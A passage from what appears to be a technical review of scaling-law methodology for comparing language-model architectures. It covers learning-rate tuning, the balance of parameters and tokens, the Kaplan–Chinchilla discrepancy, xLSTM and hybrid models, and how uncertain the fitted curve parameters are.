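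Reuse is therefore reasonable for closely related architectures. At the size and token count of the 24-layer Qwen3.5 model at 10^20 FLOPs, the two laws give learning rates only 6 percent apart, well within their errors. But a difference like the one Cerruti and colleagues found between standard and linear attention, a factor of about 3.3, would raise the loss by about 0.04 nats at 10^18 FLOPs and 0.02 at 10^20 if the Qwen3.5 formula applied. This increase is about as large as the whole gap between the ArchSpace baselines at the smallest budget. Because it shrinks with scale, the new architecture would also seem to be catching up when it was not.

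The laws are also unreliable outside the range of the fit. For the long runs of the 1-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, at about 130 tokens per parameter, the law predicted a best learning rate of about 0.0008 with batches of 4 million tokens. The best rate was actually 0.003, and the predicted rate gave a loss 0.024 nats higher. Wang and colleagues then used Qwen3.5's settings for OLMo3 without a separate search, so the comparison at this size is between a tuned model and an untuned one. The full search for Qwen3.5, including a later stage of training on long texts, took about 13 times the compute of OLMo3's single run.

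Researchers also can't safely take a learning-rate law from another project. For a fixed model, the ArchSpace laws lower the learning rate as training gets longer, while the OpenEuroLLM law and StepLaw raise it. The projects used different optimizers, schedules and ways of scaling the layers.

### The gap between diffusion and autoregressive models

An autoregressive model learns to predict the next token, while a masked diffusion model learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a passage. Strictly speaking, they differ in training objective rather than architecture, but comparing them shows how much a measured gap can depend on method. In 2024, Nie and colleagues estimated that diffusion models needed about 16 times as much training compute as autoregressive models to reach the same loss. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models to re-examine that estimate in *Revisiting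 the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*.

| Change, in order | Compute needed relative to autoregressive, at 10^20 FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Original scoring | 17.8 |
| Exact scoring in the order used to generate text | 12.8 |
| Generation in blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 |
| Separate encoder and decoder | 7.8 |
| Blocks of 8 tokens | 4.6 |
| Blocks of 4 tokens | 3.0 |

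The first reduction came from rescoring the same trained models. The original score was an upper bound on the diffusion model's loss, averaged over random orders of filling in tokens. In practice, the model fills in the token it is most confident about first, and scoring in that order cut the multiple by 28 percent.

The other reductions came from changing the models. Block diffusion works through a passage from left to right, one block at a time, and fills in the tokens within each block in any order. A separate encoder handles the finished text while a decoder fills in the current block, which reduces the compute needed for each training step. With these changes, the figure is 7.8 at a block size of 32 and 3.0 at a block size of 4. But smaller blocks bring the model closer to ordinary next-token prediction and weaken the main attraction of diffusion, which is generating many tokens at once.

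Wang, He and colleagues used one learning rate, 0.0004, and one batch size for all ten model variants at every model size, to match the earlier study. They acknowledge that this can distort a scaling curve. The effect on the headline multiple is probably modest. If the diffusion model with blocks of 32 tokens lost 0.02 nats to poor tuning, correcting it would lower the multiple from 7.8 to about 6.9. Tuning would have to recover more than 0.3 nats to close the gap.

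### Signs of mistuning

The range of learning rates tried is the easiest thing to check. If the best rate is the highest or lowest in the range, a better one may lie outside it. In Seo and colleagues' runs without μP, Mamba's best rate at the two larger widths was the lowest they tried, so its true optimum may have fallen further than it appeared to. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) reports a similar problem for looped models, which pass text through the same layers several times. In short trials with eight loops, the highest rate tested gave the lowest loss. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the eight-loop model scored 76.35 at that rate and 75.42 at a rate one-third lower, while a two-loop model scored 75.28. Nearly all of the apparent benefit of extra loops disappeared at the lower rate, though each score came from a single run.

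An implausibly weak baseline is another warning sign of poor tuning. In *Voltic* (2026), a transformer did badly on a standard recall task that should have been easy for it. A smaller learning rate made its score nearly perfect, but its scores on three harder versions of the task stayed low, so the learning rate explained only the first failure.

Kinks in the scaling curve, spikes in the loss during training and unusually small weights all suggest poor tuning, as in Xiao's experiments. Poor tuning can also produce a smooth curve. QK-Norm smoothed the constant-rate curve, but the curve was still too high.

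A more sensitive test uses the whole course of training. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) divided each model's reducible loss by its final value and plotted the result against the fraction of training completed. When they scaled the settings well, the curves for different model sizes nearly coincided. When they used a constant learning rate instead of μP in a simple network, the curves separated even at small sizes where the final losses were nearly identical. The test could therefore reveal a bad rule for scaling the settings before the scaling curve bends. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same agreement in families of language models when the settings suited the amount of training data. The curves can also separate because token counts grow too fast or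 too slowly with model size, so a mismatch alone does not show that the learning rate is the cause.

Some papers test directly whether settings can be reused. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) compared learning rates in models with two, four and eight loops, at three sizes and with three random seeds each. The rates ranked in nearly the same order for each number of loops, with average rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.96. This justified tuning on models with few loops, which need less compute.

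## Finding each architecture's best balance of parameters and tokens

After tuning, researchers must decide how to split each compute budget between model size and training tokens. A scaling curve should pass through the lowest loss the architecture can reach at each budget. If one architecture trains near its best split and the other trains far from it, part of the gap between their curves comes from the split.

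### Deriving the best split from the loss surface

The surface L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, from Hoffmann and colleagues, has a single best split for each budget. If C = 6ND is fixed, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens, because D = C/(6N). Substituting this for D leaves N as the only unknown:

L(N) = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the parameter penalty falls and the data penalty rises. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by N gives

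αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, put this condition in words: at the optimum, a 1 percent increase in model size changes the loss by as much as a 1 percent increase in data. Anywhere else, a developer could lower the loss by moving compute from one to the other. Solving for N and D gives

N* = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D* = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

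and dividing one by the other gives the best number of tokens per parameter:

D*/N* = (βB/αA)^(2/(α+β)) × (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

As compute grows, the ratio stays the same if α and β are equal, falls if α is smaller than β, and rises if α is larger. The irreducible loss E does not appear in the formula, so uncertainty about E affects the ratio only through the other fitted values.

With the values that Besiroglu and colleagues obtained, the best split of Chinchilla's compute is 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, or about 18 tokens per parameter. That is close to the split Hoffmann and colleagues used. At 10^20 FLOPs, the same formula gives 23 tokens per parameter.

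### Finding the same point with an IsoFLOP sweep

An IsoFLOP sweep finds the best split between parameters and tokens by experiment. The table shows the loss that the surface from Besiroglu and colleagues predicts for each of five models trained with 10^20 FLOPs.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 billion | 83.3 billion | 417 | 2.653 |
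| 0.4 billion | 41.7 billion | 104 | 2.580 |
| 0.8 billion | 20.8 billion | 26 | 2.554 |
| 1.6 billion | 10.4 billion | 6.5 | 2.572 |
| 3.2 billion | 5.2 billion | 1.6 | 2.637 |

Loss plotted against the logarithm of model size forms a U-shaped curve that is close to a parabola near its minimum. A parabola through the three middle points has its minimum at about 0.85 billion parameters, which agrees with the exact formula.

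Hoffmann and colleagues ran sweeps at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, and fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget. They then fitted a power law through the minima and found that the best model size grows as C^0.49, where C is compute. They also tried two other methods. Picking the lowest of many training curves at each amount of compute gave an exponent of 0.50, and fitting loss as a function of both parameters and tokens gave 0.46.

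Because the parabola is shallow, small errors in the loss cause larger errors in the estimated ratio of tokens to parameters. If chance raised the loss of the 1.6-billion-parameter model by 0.01 nats, the parabola's minimum would move to 0.79 billion parameters and the ratio would rise from 23 to 27.

A sweep has the advantage that it does not depend on the formula for the surface. Videau and colleagues fitted two formulas to Farseer, a public set of 404 training runs. One was the usual sum of penalties. The other raised that sum to a fitted power k:

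L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

For given values of A, B, α and β, the power k does not move the minimum, but including it changes the fitted values. Extrapolated to 2 × 10^25 FLOPs, the usual formula gave a best ratio of about 380 tokens per parameter. The version with k gave between 20 and 40, as did two estimates made from the measured slopes of the loss without either formula. With k included, the best ratio fell as compute grew on Farseer but rose on the researchers' own runs. A ratio measured on small models is therefore a poor guide to much larger ones, even within the transformer family.

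### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as C^0.88, where C is compute, and adjusted this to C^0.73 to correct for batches that were too large. An exponent of 0.73 means that the best number of tokens per parameter falls as compute grows, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of about 0.5 keeps it nearly constant.

Porian and colleagues reproduced the first result on two datasets and then changed the procedure one step at a time.

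| Procedure, with changes added in order | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter on RefinedWeb, across budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8–1,536 |
| Output layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9–232 |
| Warmup shortened | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7–50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10–39 |
| Settings tuned by model size, constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14–16 |

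Leaving the output layer out of the parameter count N reduces N and the compute estimate C = 6ND by the same factor. This factor is much larger for small models, so their points on a log-log plot of best size against compute move further down and to the left, along a line with a slope of 1. Because the true slope is about 0.5, this makes the fitted line steeper.

The warmup error also affected small models most. Kaplan and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over about 1.57 billion tokens for models of every size. At the smallest budgets, the best run would have ended before or soon after the warmup did. Small models had to train for longer to get past the warmup, so the best token count came out too high and the best size too low. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to each model's parameter count.

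Porian and colleagues' last correction was to tune the batch size, the learning rate and one of the optimizer's averaging settings for each model size. With batches of about half a million tokens, the best small runs had lasted only a few hundred steps. After this correction, their fit predicted a best model size for Chinchilla's compute that was within 15 percent of Chinchilla's actual size.

Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the high exponent to the fixed learning-rate schedule, but matching the decay to each run lowered it only from 0.60 to 0.57. The final procedure reached about 0.5 with no decay. Decay still lowered the loss substantially and continued to help at larger scales. A constant learning rate can therefore be good enough for finding the best balance even where it would be unreliable for comparing the final losses of two architectures.

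Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. They looked at the embedding parameters, which hold a vector for each token in the vocabulary and which Kaplan and colleagues had left out. These parameters grow in proportion to a model's width, while the rest grow roughly as the cube of the width if depth and width increase together. For the models Hoffmann and colleagues used, Pearce and Song estimated

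total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N excludes embeddings. The two parts are equal at about 10 million parameters each, and embeddings become negligible in very large models. Pearce and Song then used the Chinchilla surface to simulate 20 models in Kaplan and colleagues' size range, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. Fitting a power law without the embedding parameters produced an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, even though the surface itself implied about 0.5. In a small experiment with five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, they found 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

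Porian and colleagues agree with Pearce and Song that miscounting parameters in small models was a main cause, but Pearce and Song did not identify the warmup problem. Porian and colleagues' evidence on warmup is stronger because they tested it directly, at about the same scale as the original study and with roughly a thousand times the compute of Pearce and Song's experiment. When they kept the tuned settings but restored the old parameter count and warmup, they got an exponent of 0.72, almost exactly Kaplan and colleagues' adjusted figure.

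### What a borrowed ratio costs

The common default of twenty tokens per parameter comes from transformers trained with one group's data and settings, and other architectures may need a different ratio. Porian and colleagues mention research on multilayer perceptrons, simple networks without attention, in which the best model size grew only as C^0.35, where C is training compute. Data would then have to grow much faster than model size, so no fixed ratio would stay right as compute increased.

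The surface from Besiroglu and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much a wrong ratio of tokens to parameters raises the loss. At 10^20 FLOPs, the loss rises by about 0.006 nats if the ratio is twice or half the best value, by 0.023 nats if it is off by a factor of four, and by 0.09 nats if it is off by a factor of 16. To make up the difference, the model needs about 19 percent more compute in the second case and almost double the compute in the third.

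A shared ratio of tokens to parameters does little harm if it is within a factor of two of the best value for both architectures. But if 20 tokens per parameter suits the baseline and the new architecture would do best at 5 or 80, training both at 20 raises the new one's loss by two-thirds of the 0.034-nat gap measured between the two ArchSpace baselines at 10^20 FLOPs.

### The xLSTM study

Beck and colleagues made one of the most thorough attempts to find the best balance separately for transformers and xLSTM models. Of their 672 training runs, 292 used transformers and 380 used xLSTM models. The models had between 80 million and 7 billion parameters and trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens, and each run used between 2.8 × 10^18 and 8.5 × 10^22 FLOPs.

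At equal compute, the best xLSTM models had a lower loss than the best transformers throughout this range. xLSTM also kept its advantage when both architectures trained on far more tokens than the compute-optimal number. Beck and colleagues fitted a separate power law, without an irreducible loss, at each ratio from 22 to 550 tokens per parameter. The exponents stayed between 0.047 and 0.050 for the transformer and between 0.046 and 0.047 for xLSTM, so longer training kept helping both at a steady rate. The transformer's exponent was slightly larger at every ratio. If that difference is real, xLSTM's lead would shrink very slowly with scale.

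The IsoFLOP sweeps showed that the two architectures differ in their best balance of parameters and tokens for a given compute budget. The figures below come from the power laws that Beck and colleagues fitted to the minima of their sweeps, which used passages of 8,192 tokens.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Best transformer | Best xLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^18 | 0.14 billion parameters, 5.4 billion tokens | 0.23 billion parameters, 5.3 billion tokens |
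| 10^20 | 0.72 billion parameters, 17.9 billion tokens | 1.06 billion parameters, 17.2 billion tokens |
| 6 × 10^20 | 2.0 billion parameters, 38.3 billion tokens | 2.8 billion parameters, 36.2 billion tokens |

The best xLSTM model is 40 to 60 percent larger than the best transformer, but their token counts are almost the same. The transformer therefore has more tokens per parameter: 25 compared with 16 at 10^20 FLOPs, and 19 compared with 13 at 6 × 10^20.

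Beck and colleagues suggest that xLSTM does better because its compute-optimal models are larger. When they plotted loss against model size, the compute-optimal models of both architectures fell close to a single line. A transformer uses part of its compute to compare tokens, while xLSTM can use that compute for more or wider layers. Their 714-million-parameter transformer, which is close to the best size at 10^20 FLOPs, has a width of 1,408, so by the earlier formula T/12d, attention adds about 48 percent to the compute of its layers.

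Using fewer operations per token may be only half of the explanation. According to the fitted power laws, a transformer with 1 billion parameters is compute-optimal at 1.78 × 10^20 FLOPs and 22.8 billion tokens, while an xLSTM model of the same size is optimal at 0.90 × 10^20 FLOPs and 16.4 billion tokens. If the two reach about the same loss, as the shared line suggests, xLSTM needs about half the compute. It uses about 30 percent fewer operations per token and about 28 percent fewer tokens, so the two reductions contribute about equally.

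The length of the training passages also affects the best size. Beck and colleagues repeated the sweeps at 2,048 and 16,384 tokens, and their fits give the following optima at 10^20 FLOPs.

| Passage length (tokens) | Best transformer | Best xLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.81 billion parameters, 21.0 billion tokens | 1.11 billion parameters, 16.2 billion tokens |
| 8,192 | 0.72 billion parameters, 17.7 billion tokens | 1.05 billion parameters, 17.6 billion tokens |
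| 16,384 | 0.61 billion parameters, 15.4 billion tokens | 1.05 billion parameters, 17.0 billion tokens |

As passages get longer, attention takes more of the transformer's compute budget, so the best model has a quarter fewer parameters and trains on about a quarter fewer tokens. Its best ratio stays near 25 tokens per parameter, but a transformer sized for short passages would be too large for long ones. The best xLSTM model shrinks by only about 5 percent.

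A larger model usually takes longer to run, but xLSTM's recurrent layers offset some of the extra time. With a prompt of 16,000 tokens, xLSTM produced its first token 30 to 50 percent sooner than a transformer of the same size. After that prompt, the largest xLSTM model generated each later token faster than the smallest transformer.

The researchers developed xLSTM themselves, at Johannes Kepler University Linz and the company NXAI. They trained both architectures with a recipe derived from an earlier xLSTM model and tuned the learning rate only for selected model sizes. The transformer's best size grew as C^0.575, close to the 0.571 that Porian and colleagues found before they tuned the settings for each size. In an appendix, the xLSTM researchers attribute the difference from Chinchilla's exponent to learning-rate decay, but Porian and colleagues' experiments suggest that tuning is the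 cause. Imperfect settings in small models may therefore partly explain the fall in the best ratio, from 38 to 19 tokens per parameter for the transformer.

The transformer in the study used full attention in every layer. The gap would probably be smaller against a transformer with mostly sliding-window layers, such as OLMo3, which uses a much smaller share of its compute on attention. A poorly chosen ratio of parameters to tokens probably doesn't explain the gap, because the sweeps covered each architecture's optimum.

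### Mixture-of-experts models and fixed token counts

The way token counts grow can also change a forecast. Clark and colleagues (2022) studied how mixture-of-experts models improve with size and number of experts. Li and colleagues give their formula, written here with K for the number of experts:

log L = a log N + b log K + c log N log K + d

N is the size of the equivalent dense model, which uses all of its parameters for every token. Using K experts changes the logarithm of the loss by (b + c log N) log K. Clark and colleagues found that experts helped less as models grew, which corresponds to a negative b and a positive c. If we extrapolate the formula far enough, the benefit disappears at the size where log N = −b/c.

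But every model in the study trained on the same number of tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that this might underestimate the benefit of experts, and the loss surface shows why. Suppose experts reduce the parameter penalty as much as quadrupling N would, without adding compute or changing the data penalty. The surface from Besiroglu and colleagues then gives the following reductions in reducible loss.

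| Size of the dense model | All models trained on 100 billion tokens | 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion parameters | 31% | 19% |
| 10 billion parameters | 17% | 20% |

With a fixed token count, the data penalty makes up a growing share of the reducible loss as models get larger. Experts don't reduce the data penalty in this example, so they seem to become less useful. If the number of tokens grows with the model, both penalties shrink together and the benefit of experts stays nearly constant.

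Krajewski and colleagues (2024) increased the token count as well as the model size and found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models widened with scale. The calculation explains why the decline can disappear, but not the widening. For the advantage to widen, experts would have to make the loss fall faster with scale or become more effective in some other way as models grow.

A tokens-per-parameter ratio taken from dense transformers is also ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models. If a model has 10 billion parameters and activates 1 billion for each token, 20 tokens per active parameter gives 20 billion training tokens, while 20 per total parameter gives 200 billion. The dense experiments don't support either number, so the ratio has to come from a sweep of the mixture-of-experts design itself.

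### How weakly a fitted surface can fix the ratio

When the exponents α and β are equal, the formula for the best number of tokens per parameter reduces to

D*/N* = (B/A)^(1/α)

In one of their fits for Olmo Hybrid, Merrill and colleagues set both exponents to 0.22 for every architecture. This makes 1/α about 4.5, so a 1 percent error in either A or B changes the ratio by about 4.5 percent.

| | A | B | Best tokens per parameter |
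|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 71.8 | 94.9 | 3.6 |
| Hybrid | 70.1 | 83.7 | 2.2 |

These ratios are far below 20, but the fit barely constrains them. Even if A is exactly right, the 95 percent interval for the transformer's B, 88.7 to 102.0, allows ratios from 2.6 to 4.9. The hybrid's interval, 80.2 to 87.1, allows ratios from 1.8 to 2.7. The two ranges overlap slightly, and uncertainty in A and in the shared exponent would widen both.

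The runs also covered only 10 to 160 tokens per parameter, so both calculated optima lie outside the data. Merrill and colleagues designed the fit to compare the architectures' efficiency, and it can do that without locating the optimum precisely. The fit can match the overall loss well and still leave the best ratio uncertain, because loss changes even less near the optimum with exponents of 0.22 than with Chinchilla's. A ratio four times too high or too low raises the reducible loss by only about 1.2 percent.

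If the calculated optima were right, the transformer trained at 20 tokens per parameter would need about 18 percent more compute to reach a given loss than at its optimum, and the hybrid about 30 percent more. A comparison at that ratio would then understate the hybrid's compute advantage by roughly 10 percent. IsoFLOP sweeps that included models trained on 1 to 10 tokens per parameter could test whether the optima are that low.

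## Fitting the curves and measuring the uncertainty

After the runs finish, each architecture has a list of losses, with the model size, token count and compute for each one. Fitting a curve reduces this list to a few parameters, such as an exponent or a data coefficient. A claim that one architecture uses data more efficiently depends on these parameters, which are often much less certain than the curve they describe.

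### The fitting procedure

The first step is to choose a formula. To compare the best losses at each budget, a researcher can fit L = E + kC^(-a), which has three unknowns. To separate the effects of model size and data, the researcher needs the surface L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, which has five. In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) propose a formula that can also describe bends and overfitting but has many more unknowns.

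The second step is to define the error. Most recent studies compare logarithms, r = ln(predicted loss) − ln(measured loss), so that a 1 percent error counts equally at every scale. They then minimize the sum of a Huber loss over all runs:

H(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) if |r| > δ

The Huber loss squares small errors but penalizes large ones only in proportion to their size, so one failed run can't pull the curve far. Wang and colleagues set δ, the threshold between small and large errors, to 0.001. A run that misses by 2 percent then counts 39 times as much as one that misses by 0.1 percent, compared with 400 times under squared errors. The choice hardly mattered on their own data. For Qwen3.5, the average error was 0.13 percent with either method.

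The third step is to search for the values that minimize the total error. An optimizer can get stuck in a poor solution, so researchers start it from many initial values and keep the best result. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the five-parameter search is difficult. In a simulation without noise, the total error curved about 3.5 × 10^11 times more sharply in the steepest direction than in the flattest. The two flattest directions consisted almost entirely of changes in the coefficients A and B, so an optimizer could find the exponents but stop before it found the right coefficients.

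For any given α and β, however, the surface is linear in E, A and B, so least squares finds those three exactly. Czech and colleagues therefore search over only the two exponents, which reduces the ratio to about 11. They minimize squared errors in the loss itself.

The last step is to estimate the uncertainty, usually with a bootstrap. For Olmo Hybrid, Merrill and colleagues had 35 points per architecture. They drew points at random with replacement, so some appeared more than once and others not at all, and fitted the surface again. They repeated this 1,000 times and took the middle 95 percent of each parameter's fitted values as its interval.

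These intervals are probably too narrow, because the 35 points came from only seven runs and are not independent. Resampling whole runs would account for this. No bootstrap can detect an error that affects all the runs, such as a wrong formula or a learning rate that suits one architecture better than another.

### Why different numbers can fit the same data

If the measurements stop well above both floors, a curve with a high floor and a steep descent can look much like one with a low floor and a gentle descent. The table shows how much the fit can vary for the best Qwen3.5 losses at the five ArchSpace budgets. For each assumed floor E, it lists the exponent and forecast from a straight line fitted to log(L − E) against log C.

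| Assumed E | Fitted exponent a | Largest error at the five budgets (nats) | Forecast loss at 10^22 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.089 | 0.013 | 2.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.106 | 0.010 | 2.24 |
| 1.8 | 0.132 | 0.005 | 2.30 |
| 2.1 | 0.175 | 0.016 | 2.38 |

Curves with floors (E) of 1.5 and 1.8 both fit to within 0.01 nats, but their exponents differ by a quarter and their forecasts by 0.055 nats. The gap between the forecasts is larger than Qwen3.5's measured lead over OLMo3 at any of the budgets. Fitting E separately for each architecture can therefore turn a small amount of noise into an apparent difference in slope.

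Coefficients and exponents trade off in the same way. Hoffmann and colleagues published a fit with E = 1.69, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. In the 2024 refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, E rises to 1.82, β to 0.37 and B to five times its published value. The predicted loss for Chinchilla changes only from 1.94 to 1.97, because the changes in B, β and the floor E largely offset each other.

Besiroglu and colleagues also found that the published confidence intervals were implausibly narrow. Intervals that tight would have required more than 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann and colleagues probably used fewer than 500. The refitted surface, unlike the published one, agreed with the two other methods in the original paper.

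### Fitting the best points or the whole surface

ArchSpace uses both approaches. In the setting that needs the least compute, a researcher trains one model at each of five budgets and fits a three-parameter curve to their losses. In the other settings, the researcher fits a surface to the results for every combination of size and budget. The Qwen3.5 ladder has 27 such combinations.

A curve fitted to five losses needs no assumption about how model size and data combine, but it ignores most of the runs in a sweep. If those losses are the lowest from a large search, they also tend to come from lucky runs, which favors the architecture with more runs. A surface fitted to all the sizes can place the optimum between two of them, but a wrong formula can distort the result.

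The choice can change a forecast considerably. With E = 1.8 for both ArchSpace baselines, curves through their five best losses predict that Qwen3.5 will lead by 0.028 nats at 10^21 FLOPs. With E = 1.5 for both, the predicted lead is 0.029, so an error in a shared floor barely changes it. Wang and colleagues fitted surfaces with a separate floor for each baseline, and these predict a lead of only 0.002. In larger runs they trained as a check, Qwen3.5 did slightly better than its surface predicted and OLMo3 slightly worse, which suggests a lead of about 0.02.

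A third option is to fit a parabola to each IsoFLOP sweep, but Czech and colleagues show that this gives biased estimates even without noise, because the U-shaped curve is symmetric only if α and β are equal. When they sampled the published Chinchilla surface at sizes from one-sixteenth to 16 times the optimum, the parabolas underestimated the best token count at 10^24 FLOPs by 5.1 percent. With sizes within a factor of two of the optimum, the error was 0.3 percent.

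An off-center sweep also biases the estimated optimum toward the middle of the tested range. If the sweeps drift further off-center as compute grows, the fitted exponent is wrong too. Fitting parabolas to the published Llama 3 sweeps gave an optimal token count about 60 percent higher than fitting a surface did. Using the parabola estimate at Llama 3's full budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs would waste about 6.5 percent of the compute. Nearly all of the disagreement between the two fits disappeared when Czech and colleagues removed the sweeps that were off-center or too flat.

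Reusing the baseline's range of model sizes for a new architecture can cause this problem, since the new architecture may have a different best size. The problem mostly distorts the estimated balance of parameters and tokens. Comparing the lowest losses is much safer because the loss changes very little near the optimum.

### Letting model size and data interact

The usual surface is additive, so a given increase in data lowers the loss by the same amount for every model size. The ArchSpace runs contradict this. Tripling the tokens from 1.5 to 4.4 billion lowered the best loss of the 93-million-parameter Qwen3.5 model by 0.156 nats. Tripling them from 1.9 to 5.8 billion lowered the best loss of the 736-million-parameter model by 0.183 nats. The additive surface predicts a smaller drop for the larger model, because it already had more data.

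Videau and colleagues found the same kind of error across Farseer's grid of model sizes and token counts. The additive surface was accurate in the middle of the grid, but it was too high in some places and too low in others toward the corners, where model size and data were most unbalanced. Their coupled surface, L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k, corrects this with the outer exponent k.

If k is below 1, extra data helps larger models more, and extra parameters help more when there is more data. Wang and colleagues fitted both formulas to the lowest loss for each combination of size and budget, using training FLOPs per token in place of N. Videau and colleagues tested theirs on runs beyond the range of the fit, on both Farseer and SK-Grid, their own set of 134 runs.

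| Dataset | Fitted k | Tested on | Average error, additive | Average error, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArchSpace, Qwen3.5 | 0.51 | The fitted points | 0.48% | 0.13% |
| ArchSpace, OLMo3 | 0.40 | The fitted points | 0.62% | 0.11% |
| Farseer | 0.41 | Larger models with more tokens | 2.46% | 2.31% |
| SK-Grid | 0.31 | Larger models with more tokens | 5.17% | 0.70% |

An extra parameter almost always improves the fit to the points used for fitting, so the first two rows are weak evidence on their own. The held-out tests are more convincing, though their results vary. On SK-Grid the error fell by a factor of seven, while on Farseer's largest runs the improvement was within the variation between repeated fits. The coupled surface did better on Farseer when only one quantity went beyond the fitted range, with the error falling from 1.48 to 0.47 percent for larger models and from 1.98 to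 0.88 percent for longer training.

These errors are large enough to affect a comparison. For OLMo3, an error of 0.62 percent is about 0.017 nats at the largest budget, which is half of Qwen3.5's lead there. The coupled surface also makes the coefficients harder to interpret, since B/D^β is no longer a penalty in nats. Comparing the losses the two surfaces predict is safer than comparing their values of B.

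### Olmo Hybrid with five free parameters

Merrill and colleagues fitted the additive surface to a transformer based on Olmo 3, a purely recurrent Gated DeltaNet model, and a hybrid of the two. All three used the same data, optimizer settings and rule for batch size. They averaged the loss over eleven text collections.

In the first fit, each architecture had its own value for all five parameters. The 95 percent intervals are in brackets.

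| | Transformer | Hybrid | Pure Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.65 (1.11–1.87) | 1.60 (1.25–1.72) | 1.46 (1.16–1.75) |
| A | 108.8 (21.2–448.7) | 71.1 (24.8–145.3) | 36.2 (19.0–113.3) |
| α | 0.25 (0.14–0.34) | 0.23 (0.15–0.27) | 0.18 (0.14–0.26) |
| B | 83.5 (29.6–495.0) | 81.7 (37.4–219.6) | 102.7 (52.1–214.8) |
| β | 0.21 (0.15–0.30) | 0.22 (0.18–0.27) | 0.23 (0.19–0.26) |

The intervals overlap in every row, so this fit cannot show which parameter differs between the architectures. The upper end of the interval for the transformer's B is 17 times the lower end. The fits still match the data closely, with an R² of at least 0.998 and errors within about 1 percent. A high R² is easy to get here because model size and training length change the loss far more than architecture does.

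The intervals are wide partly because of the choice of runs. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that A and B become hard to separate when α and β are nearly equal and the runs cover a narrow range of tokens per parameter. The paper derives a minimum spread for these ratios, and 11 of 24 published designs met it. With an exponent of 0.22, the five ratios in the Olmo Hybrid study (10 to 160) reach about two-thirds of that minimum. According to the paper, near misses like this leave the split between size and data weakly determined but don't make the fit unusable.

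### What fixing the exponents assumes

To narrow the intervals, Merrill and colleagues fit the curves again with α and β fixed at 0.22, about the average of the free estimates, for all three architectures. This fit gave a B of 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, with intervals that do not overlap. With β at 0.22, the hybrid's 12 percent lower B means it needs about 44 percent fewer tokens than the transformer to reach the same data penalty. The pure Gated DeltaNet model had a B of 90.8, and its interval overlapped the transformer's.

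Fixing the exponents forces each penalty, for limited size and for limited data, to shrink at the same rate in all three architectures, so any real difference in rate shows up in E, A or B. In the free fit, the hybrid and the transformer have almost the same B, and the hybrid's advantage in data comes from a slightly larger β (0.219 compared with 0.213). At 20 billion tokens, the free fit gives data penalties of about 0.45 nats for the hybrid and 0.53 for the transformer, and the fixed fit gives 0.45 and 0.51. The hybrid has the smaller data penalty at this scale in both fits, but its advantage comes from β in the free fit and from B in the fixed fit.

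If the hybrid's β were just 0.005 larger, its data penalty at 20 billion tokens would still be 12 percent lower even if both architectures had the same B. When β is fitted freely, its intervals are more than ten times as wide as that difference. Merrill and colleagues defend the shared exponents partly with a theory of expressive power and partly by noting that the free estimates are statistically indistinguishable. But with intervals this wide, this is weak evidence that the exponents are equal. The narrow intervals for B also leave out uncertainty about the value of 0.22.

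### Forecasts and savings

The data constrain the predicted losses more tightly than the individual parameters. The forecasts below come from the free fit and use each architecture's own compute-optimal size.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Transformer loss | Hybrid loss | 95% interval for hybrid minus transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.57 | 3.46 | −0.19 to −0.05 |
| 10^19 | 3.12 | 3.04 | −0.11 to −0.05 |
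| 10^20 | 2.78 | 2.71 | −0.10 to −0.04 |
| 10^21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | −0.11 to +0.01 |
| 10^22 | 2.31 | 2.27 | −0.14 to +0.06 |

Up to 10^20 FLOPs, the hybrid's advantage is clear, even though it cannot be attributed to any one parameter of the free fit. At 10^22 FLOPs, the forecast loss is 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer, and the interval for the difference includes zero. The compute-optimal models at that budget would have 21.6 and 13.5 billion parameters, while the largest models in the fit had about 1 billion. The free fits predicted the losses of three finished models, with 7 or 32 billion parameters, to within 2 percent, but an error of that size is about as large as the forecast gap.

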